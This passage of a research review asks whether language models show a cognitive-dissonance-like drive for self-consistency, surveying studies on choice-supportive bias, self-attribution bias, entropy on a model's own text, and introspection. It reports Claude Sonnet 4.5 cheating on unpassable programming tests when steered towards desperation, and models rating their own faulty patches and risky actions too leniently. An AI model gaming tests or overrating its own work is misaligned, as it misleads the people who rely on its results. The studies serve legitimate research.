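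This is still not strong evidence. The question about vision does not fit, since choice did not strengthen the effect of the critical essay even though GPT-4o considered Putin fairly visionary. The ratings may also have had little room to fall further, as the rating of his effect on Russia was already down to 2.3 after GPT-4o was ordered to write a critical essay. Inference about the writer also predicts a similar pattern, because a freely written essay reveals more about its writer when it expresses an unexpected opinion. Neither study used praise or an excuse to try to relieve any tension, so neither tested the condition that would distinguish a motive from inference.

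### Classic experiments on another model

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ran three classic experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. One was a version of the peg-turning experiment, with payments of 5 and 200 dollars. The model played 50 participants in each group. In the plain version, it continued the participant's story. In three other versions, it first worked through a set of questions based on a psychological theory.

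The version based on Festinger had the model list the participant's attitudes and beliefs and look for a conflict among them. If it found an important one, it noted that the participant felt discomfort and chose among three ways to resolve it. A participant called Priya, for example, had agreed to call a boring task enjoyable for five dollars, and settled on the thought that five dollars was a reasonable amount for a quick favour. The version based on Aronson counted only conflicts with the participant's view of themselves as moral and competent. The version based on Bem involved no conflict or discomfort. It asked what kind of person the participant was, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do in it. These are the average ratings of how enjoyable the task was, from −5 to +5:

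| Version | 5 dollars | 200 dollars | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Festinger | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |

Matyas and colleagues emphasise that the plain model did not reproduce the human pattern, in which a smaller payment leads to a higher rating. Whatever the payment, the model rated the task much higher than in the control group after the participant had agreed to call it enjoyable. This would be expected if the word "enjoyable" in the story simply made a favourable rating more likely, and it resembles GPT-4o's shift under orders.

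With suitable questions, the same network simulated participants who behaved as dissonance theory predicts, so a network can simulate a motive without being changed. However, the version based on Bem, in which participants only draw inferences, produced much the same ratings as the version based on Festinger, in which they reduce discomfort. Researchers therefore can't use the effect of payment to tell which process produced the ratings, and they can't use the effect of choice to tell which one occurred in GPT-4o.

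Matyas and colleagues also had participants affirm a personal value beforehand, which reduced attitude change in all three theory-based versions. The version based on Bem has no discomfort to relieve. It still showed this reduction, but only when the value was relevant to the task, such as helpfulness before doing somebody a favour. A relevant value can supply another reason for the act, so a test for a motive needs praise or an excuse unrelated to the topic.

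These simulations show what a model can do when researchers steer it, but they are weaker evidence of what models do unprompted. Matyas and colleagues adjusted the stories until the theory-based versions gave the expected results. For example, early simulated participants treated turning pegs as meditation until the researchers inserted a memory of finding it tedious. Payment is also a different manipulation from choice, so the lack of a payment effect in the plain model does not contradict the GPT-4o result.

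### A human effect that people may not show

In the replication in 39 laboratories, which has the largest sample of people, participants shifted slightly towards the position in their essays, and they shifted just as much when they had no choice about writing them. Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as a mark of human-like consistency and describe a shift without choice as unusual in people. This fairly summarises the classic experiments, but not the replication. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice therefore matches the textbook account of people better than it matches the replication's results.

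One possible reason is that GPT-4o recognised the procedure from its training text, which very probably includes many descriptions of dissonance experiments. The message offering it a choice closely follows the wording psychologists use in those experiments. The model could then have written a participant who behaves as the theory predicts. It would be simulating a motive learned from psychologists' descriptions, whether or not people have that motive.

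The model could also have learned this pattern from ordinary writing, in which readers take a statement more seriously if the speaker was free not to make it. A model trained only on text from before 1957, when Festinger published his theory, could help separate the influence of ordinary writing from that of writing about dissonance. If its opinions also shifted more after an essay it had chosen to write, the effect could not come from reading about dissonance.

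## Does it matter who wrote the earlier text?

If a model has a motive to be consistent with its own past acts, its own words should influence it more than the same words from somebody else. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin still moved towards the essay's position in reruns where the user supplied the essay, but those reruns did not show whether an essay of its own would have moved them further. Several groups have tested the prediction by keeping a text fixed and changing its author.

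A text can count as a model's own because the model generated it, because it sits in the assistant's turn, or because a message attributes it to the model. In ordinary conversations, the model generates the text in the assistant's turn, and nobody needs to state who wrote it. An experimenter can separate these conditions, for example by putting another writer's words in the assistant's turn (a prefill) or by telling a model that its own answer came from somebody else.

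### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each had two possible answers, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees. A second message gave Gemma advice from a fictional second model and asked for a final answer. The researchers made the adviser agree, disagree or give no answer, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Gemma could see its first answer in its own earlier turn in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Hiding the answer this way would not work with people, because they would remember it.

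Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when the answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2 percent of visible answers and 85.0 percent of hidden ones. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a psychology term for holding an answer more firmly or confidently because one has already chosen it. They also found it in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview.

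Chance accounts for some of the changes to hidden answers, because a model that cannot see its first answer may draw the other one the second time. If it gives one option a probability of 0.77 both times, its two answers will differ in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35 percent, of cases. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of hidden answers and 0.7 percent of visible ones. But chance does not explain why the model's confidence rose when its first answer was visible, so seeing that answer must have done more than remind the model which option it had drawn.

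The same experiment also showed that disagreement from an adviser can easily override a model's tendency to keep its earlier answer, which fits badly with a strong motive to protect that answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement raised it only slightly more than the rule would. Even when the answer was visible, Gemma gave disagreement about twice the weight it deserved. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed 83.8 percent of its visible answers and 87.9 percent of its hidden ones.

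### Copying, context and credit

Gemma might simply have copied the visible answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had it pick the even number from a pair, and in some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of trials and its real answer in 8.8 percent, so it was not simply copying. The test is less informative about hard questions, because a wrong answer is easy to detect in such a trivial task. A model might still repeat the visible answer when it has little basis for rejecting it, as with the latitude of a small town. People in the choice blindness experiments were much easier to mislead, probably because they were choosing between faces and neither choice was wrong.

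Another possibility is that models rely more on what is written in their context than on what they learned in training. A model would then keep a visible answer because the answer is in the context, while the knowledge needed to reconsider it is stored in the network. To test this, the researchers listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities with four-letter names, so that both the first answer and the facts were in the context. Gemma still changed far fewer answers when they were visible than when they were not.

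In the last control, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. This removed the bias altogether, as the final row shows.

| Experiment | Answers changed when visible | Answers changed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Invented cities, with the facts in the context | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Real cities, with the first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

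Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from "a drive for self-consistency" rather than a tendency to stay close to any earlier answer. They compare it with research finding that people also remember an option more favourably if they believe they chose it.

However, they changed more than the author in their message. They also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original message contained no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Suppose Gemma, considering a question afresh, would give its earlier choice a probability of 0.6. If it treats a visible answer of its own as advice from a source that is right three times in four, which is about its real accuracy on these questions, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are multiplied by 3 and the probability rises to 0.82. If the answer comes from a source of unknown accuracy, and Gemma treats that source as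 no better than a coin toss, the probability stays at 0.6.

A model that reasons this way mistakenly counts the same evidence twice, because its first answer came from the knowledge it is using now. It can make this mistake without any wish to be consistent. Kumaran and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that visible answers serve as proxies for the evidence behind them. That would be a form of self-perception, in which the model infers what it knew from its earlier answer.

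This explanation has its own difficulty, because Gemma did not ignore the adviser even when the message put its accuracy at 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually adopted that adviser's answer unless its initial confidence had been above about 0.77. A model that follows worthless advice so readily might be expected to give some weight to an answer from a source of unknown accuracy. Stating the same accuracy for Gemma and the other model would show how much of the effect depends on the author alone.

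### Words in the assistant's turn

A model can also treat words it did not write as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each with a proposed answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

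Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried all four options for every question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and the models had generated none of them. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn rather than the user's was enough to produce what they call an "ownership bias". But an answer's position is also evidence about its accuracy, because the assistant's answers in training conversations are mostly correct, while a user who proposes an answer and asks how likely it is to be right may well be unsure. A model that predicts how such conversations usually go would therefore be more confident in the assistant's answer, even if it didn't favor its own answers.

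Research on mistakes suggests that learned patterns of this kind matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output when they would correct the same error coming from outside. It calls this difference a blind spot and measures it at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error led models to correct themselves more often. In ordinary writing a correction often follows that word, but the word contains no information about the mistake and would not relieve a wish to be right. Models trained on few examples of writers correcting themselves also rarely began a correction after their own errors.

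### Text the model really wrote

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both where a text appeared and who had actually written it. In one experiment, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) to fix real software problems, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers tested whether each patch worked. They presented the same patch in three ways: in a user's message in a fresh context, in the assistant's previous turn, or in the same reply where the model had just written it.

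AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the score was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the same reply. The chance of ranking a faulty patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 or 11 in 100. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty patches, perhaps because working patches already had high ratings and less room to rise.

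GPT-5 could judge the patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, but it was more lenient when its own work appeared in its own turn. Position alone did not have this effect, because when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its score stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were in Claude's own turn. Khullar and colleagues then had a range of models rate one another's patches. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own patches, and often hardly rose when it rated another model's.

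The pattern was less clear outside programming. In scenarios where an assistant operates a computer, models rated risky actions as safer when those actions appeared in their own turn, even though they had not generated them. For essays written by others, the direction of the shift varied by model.

A model can respond to real authorship only through features of the text, such as how predictable the wording is to it. The results on patches therefore suggest that models recognise their own work in some way. We would also expect these results if there were a motive in the network.

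Predictive coherence rules out an effect of authorship only if a model's own patch and another model's patch are equally informative about the character that wrote them, and they may not be. A patch in an unfamiliar style suggests that the assistant in this conversation is not quite the usual one, so the model has less reason to predict that this assistant will judge its work as the usual one would. This objection holds even if both patches are equally good, because a model could still infer the author from the style.

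### When a stated author makes a difference

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of simply telling a model who wrote a text. They presented insecure patches in a fresh context and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Putting the patch in the model's own earlier turn lowered the rating much more. The small effect of naming the author seems to conflict with the result for Gemma, which lost its whole preference for its first answer when a message credited that answer to another model.

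Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that telling a model it made an earlier choice can increase its bias towards the chosen option. One model chose between two candidates, each randomly assigned three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. The researchers then told a second model which candidate had won and asked it to interpret the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 for unfavourable to +5 for favourable. When the prompt stated that a candidate "was chosen", the average scores were 2.3 for the winner and −1.6 for the loser. When it stated that the candidate "was chosen by you", they were 3.5 and −2.3, although the second model had not made the choice.

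Two thirds of the final gap between the candidates was already there before the prompt named a chooser. This would make sense if a model treats somebody's choice of a candidate as evidence that the candidate was better. The additional gap is less certain because the scores varied widely, and Zhuang and colleagues report tests comparing the winner with the loser under each wording but no test comparing the two wordings. In a separate memory test, models in the GPT family also tended to attribute both good and bad features to the option they had chosen, although a motive to defend that choice should not make them remember faults it never had.

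Much of the apparent conflict probably arises because the texts differ in how much other evidence they contain. A patch can be judged on its merits, so a statement about its author adds little. An answer of "a" or "b" to a question about latitude contains no argument, so its value as evidence depends almost entirely on who gave it. A job candidate's neutral characteristics are in between, because they can be read either way.

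The experiments also used opposite statements about authorship. Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written text in the user's turn, though nothing else in the conversation supported this. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that it had not written an answer that appeared to be its own. A statement may be enough to make a model disregard signs that it wrote a text, but not enough to make it treat a text as its own when those signs are missing. Researchers could check this by also testing Khullar and colleagues' patches in the assistant's turn, with a statement that another model had written them.

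### The user's latest message and the model's earlier position

A single visible answer is a much simpler case than a long conversation, in which the user also keeps writing. Lu and colleagues tested whether the user's messages or the model's own earlier replies matter more in conversations between open models and simulated users. They converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used only those numbers to predict where the model's next reply would fall on a line between assistant-like and theatrical characters. The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position, though they note that the user's messages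 themselves depend on the earlier conversation.

These figures are compatible with considerable persistence. Suppose every message in an emotional conversation pulls the model towards −1, every message in a coding conversation pulls it towards +1, and each reply moves the model a fifth of the way from its previous position to that target. A model that starts at 0 will be at about 0.87 or −0.87 after nine replies, and the tenth reply will move it by less than 0.03. By then the latest message predicts the position very well, and a little random variation would hide the remaining movement, even though each reply keeps four fifths of the previous position.

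Another of their experiments is more informative because it holds the latest message fixed. They had a model play a role and answer an ordinary question, then asked it a harmful one, such as a question about carrying out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the line, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The earlier turn therefore still mattered, but the instruction to play the role was also still in the context, so the effect may have come from that instruction and not from the model's own reply.

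Much of this kind of drift is probably a response to what the user asks for, which doesn't require the model to be consistent with anything it has said. How much comes from the model's own replies is still unknown. Researchers could measure this by replacing the earlier replies with more assistant-like ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

### From authorship to a motive

Even a perfectly controlled experiment showing that authorship matters would not establish a motive, because predictive coherence also implies that a character will agree with its own lines more than with other people's. If the assistant or the flatmate recommends green for the kitchen, that same character will probably defend green later. In the example with a cautious and an opinionated assistant, an opinionated line from the flatmate would leave the probability that the assistant is opinionated at 0.05, since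 either kind of assistant could be talking to an opinionated flatmate. A model that only keeps track of who said what would therefore keep its own answer and change another model's more readily, as Gemma did.

It is also unclear which self a model would be consistent with. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name for at least 90 percent of the words. Through the API, where no system prompt named the model, it showed no preference. The preference returned when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Claude or Gemini, it favoured that name for more than 99 percent of the words.

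The preference thus followed the identity in the context, not the network that was running. The researchers argue against role-play as an explanation because telling models to be neutral did not remove the bias. That is evidence against the model adopting a role to please the user, but not against it simulating a character, since people who think well of themselves do not stop when asked to be neutral. Liking one's own name is also different from sticking to one's own statements, so this finding is only indirect evidence about consistency.

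*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The inserted answer affected the later one in all 22 models tested. Three were base models, so an answer in the model's own turn can influence the next one even without assistant training.

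In one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction of the effect depended on the character described in the system prompt. When the prompt described an adult answering a survey, an earlier "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely for only 12 percent of the question pairs, compared with 81 percent when it described a helpful assistant. Answering "Yes" twice is not always consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby, but both prompts used the same question pairs. A fixed drive for consistency in the network should not reverse when the character changes. However, Armstrong compared the two prompts in detail in six models and found no similar reversal in the other five.

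Gemma changed 13.1 percent of its visible answers, but 33.2 percent when they were credited to another model. The unrelated-praise test proposed earlier for the kitchen conversation could show whether this difference comes from a motive or from keeping track of speakers. Researchers could repeat the comparison with the same stated accuracy for both sources, and insert either neutral text or praise for something else, such as a poem, before asking for the final answer. Trials with the first answer hidden would serve as the control.

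Praise should narrow the gap if Gemma sticks to its own answer because of a motive, but not if it is only tracking who said what. Praise might make Gemma seem more capable, but that would make its own answer seem more reliable and so widen the gap. A narrower gap would therefore be hard to explain without a motive, whether in the network or in the character it is writing.

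## What happens inside a model when its earlier text does not fit?

If a model has a motive, the network must compute it while reading, so researchers can look for it in the network's internal activity as well as in its replies. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can record. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to these numbers, then see how the output changes. The best-studied candidate for something like discomfort is a signal of surprise.

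### Confidence after its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared how confidently models predict the next token after their own text and after other text. They measured confidence by the entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the unit is the nat. An entropy of zero means certainty, and an even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69. When the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B read its own chat replies, its median entropy was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, as if the model were choosing among almost six equally likely words.

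Chat replies and web pages differ in much more than their author, so the researchers also had Llama read its own answers to 20 questions and four other post-trained models' answers to the same questions. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and lower still when they were in the assistant's turn. Each of the other models was also most confident on its own answers, so Llama's result isn't explained by its answers being easy for any model to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text, but the gap depends heavily on model size. When models read each other's answers, the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion.

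Llama's base model showed no such gap, but the answers it read came from the post-trained version, so they were not strictly its own. OLMo-3 32B allows a better test, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. They first trained the base model on example replies, then trained it to prefer the better of two replies, and finally rewarded it for answers that a program could check. The researchers had the version from each stage read text it had generated itself:

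| Stage of training | Entropy on own text in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| After training on example replies | Lower | Higher |
| After training on preferences | Lower | Lower |
| After rewards for checked answers | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

The first two stages train a model on a fixed set of replies, not on what it is currently writing, yet the gap appeared before the last stage. So a model can react differently to its own words without practice in acting on them. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. Training on the Assistant's turns makes the model more confident there, so its own words become more predictable to it, which makes its next prediction more confident still. If this is right, the model need not identify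 itself as the author to react differently, because its own text is already unusually predictable to it.

The effect also appears outside the default Assistant role. When all five models played a pirate, each was still most confident on the pirate text it had written itself. Llama was more confident when it read a text in the role in which it had written it, and most confident when that role was the default Assistant.

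### A signal of surprise

The surprise of a word is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "cream" 0.4, "green" has a surprise of 0.51 nats and "cream" 0.92. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.67 nats, which is the entropy of the prediction. A model's own text therefore has an average surprise close to the entropy of its predictions, whereas somebody else's text will often have a higher average.

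To see how surprise affects the next prediction, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed passage and added a single token, which ranged from very likely to unlikely. If H is the entropy before the token and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

If a is 0.2, β is zero and the entropy starts at 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 3 nats raises the entropy by 40 percent, and one with a surprise of 0.5 nats lowers it by 10 percent. The real value of a was similar for the base model and the post-trained model. β was close to zero except in chats, where it was strongly negative, so the model becomes more confident there even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

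The researchers tested whether the network uses an internal record of surprise, which a correlation between surprise and entropy would not show. They sorted the network's internal activity by how surprising the latest token had been, averaged it within each group, and steered Llama towards one average or another. Steering towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the pattern for low surprise reduced it. The network also contains patterns that track entropy itself, but steering along these changed the actual entropy by no more than 0.06 nats across their whole range of 0.93. The surprise pattern therefore has an effect of its own, though the researchers do not know how this effect arises.

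Something similar happens when a reply departs from its planned topic. The post-trained Llama tends to settle on a topic before it writes the first word. The researchers gave it an open request, such as to think of a food, and started its reply with "Haggis is". For comparison, they used the same opening after a request to describe haggis, where it came from Llama's own answer. Over roughly the next 300 tokens, Llama's average entropy was higher after the open request in all eight subjects they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a request it would otherwise have answered in many ways. So the post-trained model's lower confidence probably came from a conflict with its plan, not just from the vagueness of the request.

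### Is surprise a kind of discomfort?

A motive, as defined earlier, is a state that increases in response to inconsistency, causes repair, and can be relieved by something other than repair. The surprise signal partly meets the first condition. It rises when a word does not fit the model's predictions, but such a word need not contradict anything. For example, the word "diaphanous" would be surprising in a description of kitchen cupboards, even if it were consistent with everything said before. A contradiction might also barely raise the signal. If the user had argued for cream over ten turns, the assistant's switch to cream would contradict its earlier advice but might be easy to predict.

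Surprise also changes what the model writes next, but higher entropy only spreads probability over more words. Suppose an assistant recommends green, and somebody edits its reply to recommend cream. A less confident prediction might make the assistant more likely to return to green, or it might lead the assistant to suggest blue. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models often return to their usual preference after researchers insert the opposite one into their turn, even when the models do not report that the text is foreign. This is a kind of repair, but it restores agreement with the model's training and contradicts what the assistant appears to have said. Nobody has shown that surprise causes models to return to their usual preference.

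The last condition is also untested. Steering can lower the surprise signal, but the published experiment measured only entropy. To meet the condition, lowering the signal would have to make the assistant less likely to go back to green. Predictable text about something else might also restore the model's confidence, because entropy tends to fall as unsurprising words accumulate. That alone would not count as relief, since the assistant might be just as likely to correct the inserted reply afterwards.

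The base model reacts to surprise about as strongly as the post-trained model does, even though the base model's confidence does not depend on whether it wrote the text. This is another reason to doubt that surprise is a motive for self-consistency. The reaction looks like a general feature of prediction, since an unexpected word gives a good predictor reason to be less certain about what kind of text it is, whoever wrote it.

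### Disowning a word

Models can sometimes also say that words in their turn are not theirs, but they do not seem to use the surprise signal to do so. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama that somebody might have written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then judge whether this had happened. They then replaced the intermediate results Llama had stored while reading the user's request with those from a different request, leaving the visible text unchanged.

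When Llama had freely chosen a food to write about, it correctly reported that nobody had started its reply. After the researchers swapped in the stored results from the request to describe haggis, it wrongly reported a prefill. The swap produced this mistake in all eight subjects, though in some only when made at particular points. The reverse also worked in five subjects where Llama had detected a real prefill with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Making the stored request match the prefilled topic lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

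The swap worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before Llama began to judge that answer. This suggests that the model compares the request with the reply only when it judges the reply. The researchers then split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy, which did not change the verdict, and a remainder, which reproduced the whole change. A model's statement about whether it meant to write something is therefore poor evidence of how strongly the surprise signal responded.

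Researchers can alter a model's statements about whether it intended its earlier text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when he inserted a pattern representing bread into the model's internal activity while it read the sentence, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

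Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the concept of a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did planting the right concept after the forced word instead of before it. So the model must have used something it had computed before the reply, and not just how well the word fit the sentence. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and that planting concepts creates a situation that never occurs in ordinary use.

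The invented reasons resemble those people gave in the choice blindness experiments for preferring a face they had rejected. In both cases, the speaker explains an act using evidence that somebody else has altered. For a motive to apply only to a model's own acts, the network would need some way to identify them, and Lindsey's result suggests that some models have one. The result does not show that disowning or accepting a word relieves anything, since the model was asked about the word and correctly called it an accident.

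A model may also detect something that it denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied this, yet its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. So whether an assistant admits or denies feeling tension about its earlier advice, researchers can learn little from its answer about what the network has computed.

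### Frustration and desperation

The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closer to discomfort, at least in name. Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the pattern for "desperate" while the model attempted programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one transcript, the pattern grew stronger as the tests failed and weaker once the model found a trick that passed them. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly against the pattern and about 70 percent of the time when steered strongly towards it. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating.

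Here a state inside the model strengthens when a problem arises, affects how the model responds to it, and weakens afterwards. Researchers can also intervene to weaken the state without solving the problem. However, the problem was a failed task, and the model had not contradicted anything it had said.

Another of their experiments, which is more relevant to self-consistency, included conversations in which a user criticised the assistant's earlier reply and the assistant could either stand by it or give in. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model give in more readily. If tension had made the model defend its reply, calming it should have had this effect, as the sedative did in people. But the same steering also made the model agree too readily with users' unlikely claims when it had no earlier answer to defend, so it may have made the model more agreeable in general.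 To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the kitchen test with calm steering in place of praise, and check whether it weakens the effect of the earlier remark about green more than it changes the assistant's advice in general.

It is also uncertain what these patterns represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the method using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors could identify the emotion in a story, even when the writer had avoided naming it. A story about a desperate man tends to contain words such as "arrest" that often appear near "desperate" in other texts. A rise in the "desperate" pattern may therefore partly reflect a passage's vocabulary, though this does not account for the effects of steering.

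The closest thing to distress over self-contradiction appeared during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, in behavior that Anthropic's system card for the model calls "answer thrashing". While solving a geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out that an area was 24 square centimetres and then wrote 48. Its reasoning included a complaint that it kept writing 48 by accident and a joke that a demon had possessed it, and it finally gave 48 as its answer. Training had rewarded that number because of an error in the data, and Anthropic traced the answer to an internal feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. Features for panic and frustration were active in some episodes of answer thrashing, but the panic feature was also active during many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress.

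Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports more systematic measurements of emotion patterns, averaged over 40 cases of answer thrashing. Patterns such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Calm" and "content" did the reverse. Answer thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of training transcripts.

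These patterns get stronger when the model writes something inconsistent and weaker when it corrects the error, as expected if they motivate the correction. But the model was also writing angry complaints about its mistakes, and patterns that follow the emotion in the text would change in the same way. Anthropic did not report weakening the patterns to see whether the model would stop correcting its mistakes. Similar patterns arise without any self-contradiction. When a tool returned no output, the "frustrated" pattern peaked early and the "desperate" pattern built up over 847 attempts to make the tool work. The common cause may be failure, which includes writing the wrong number.

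Another transcript may show relief without a solution. Mythos Preview was trying to prove an inequality that cannot be proved, and the "desperate" pattern fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. This resembles a person easing dissonance by deciding the matter is unimportant. However, the special case was still a way of producing an answer, so the relief did not come from an unrelated source. The pattern also rose again when the model doubted the approach would work.

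### Uncertainty when opinions change

If inconsistency disturbs a model, the disturbance might appear as uncertainty about its opinion. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own view, and the researchers showed the statement back to it. They varied the statement's claimed source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its claimed evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models often moved towards the opposing statement when the original claim was exaggerated or too absolute, and hardly moved when it was clearly false. No model consistently hardened its view the way a defensive person might.

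For two open models, the researchers could also use the probabilities of the seven options to calculate how uncertain each answer was. In Llama 3.3 70B, larger changes in this uncertainty were correlated with larger changes of opinion (0.19). In Qwen3.5-9B, opinion change was more clearly correlated with the gap between the confidence the model stated and the confidence its probabilities implied (0.18). These correlations account for less than 4 percent of the variation in opinion change. The score for opinion change also divides each shift by the strength of the source and the evidence, so a three-point shift counts as 3 after the weakest challenge but 0.19 after the strongest.

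Qi and Lerman call this process cognitive dissonance resolution, but they did not alter the model's uncertainty to test whether its opinions would change, and they describe their results as associations. The conflict also came from outside evidence. Any system that revises its opinions sensibly will become more or less certain as it does so, even without a motive to protect what it said before.

### Identities that contradict themselves

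If models had a general drive for coherence, they should prefer to give up a description of themselves that makes no sense. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on the identities that models adopt, found that models disfavored the one contradictory identity they were offered. It suggested a reason based on prediction, namely that a coherent identity gives a simpler account of whatever is producing the text. A follow-up experiment tested this with more contradictory identities on Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3.

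The system prompt gave each model an identity, such as its network weights, the current conversation, or all its running copies together. Each identity had a coherent version and one with contradictions added. For example, the contradictory version of the running-copies identity described the copies as both communicating through traces they leave and passing no traces to each other. The model then rated from 1 to 5 how much it would like to switch to each of several identities, including the one it already had.

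Every coherent identity received a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when a model already had a contradictory identity, it often preferred to keep it. When ratings were averaged over the five models, the contradictory identity in the system prompt ranked first in 36 of the 48 combinations of identity and alternatives, and second in the other 12. Much of this was due to GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which gave their current identity the top rating every time. The other three did so less often, though they also rated a contradictory identity more highly when it was their own.

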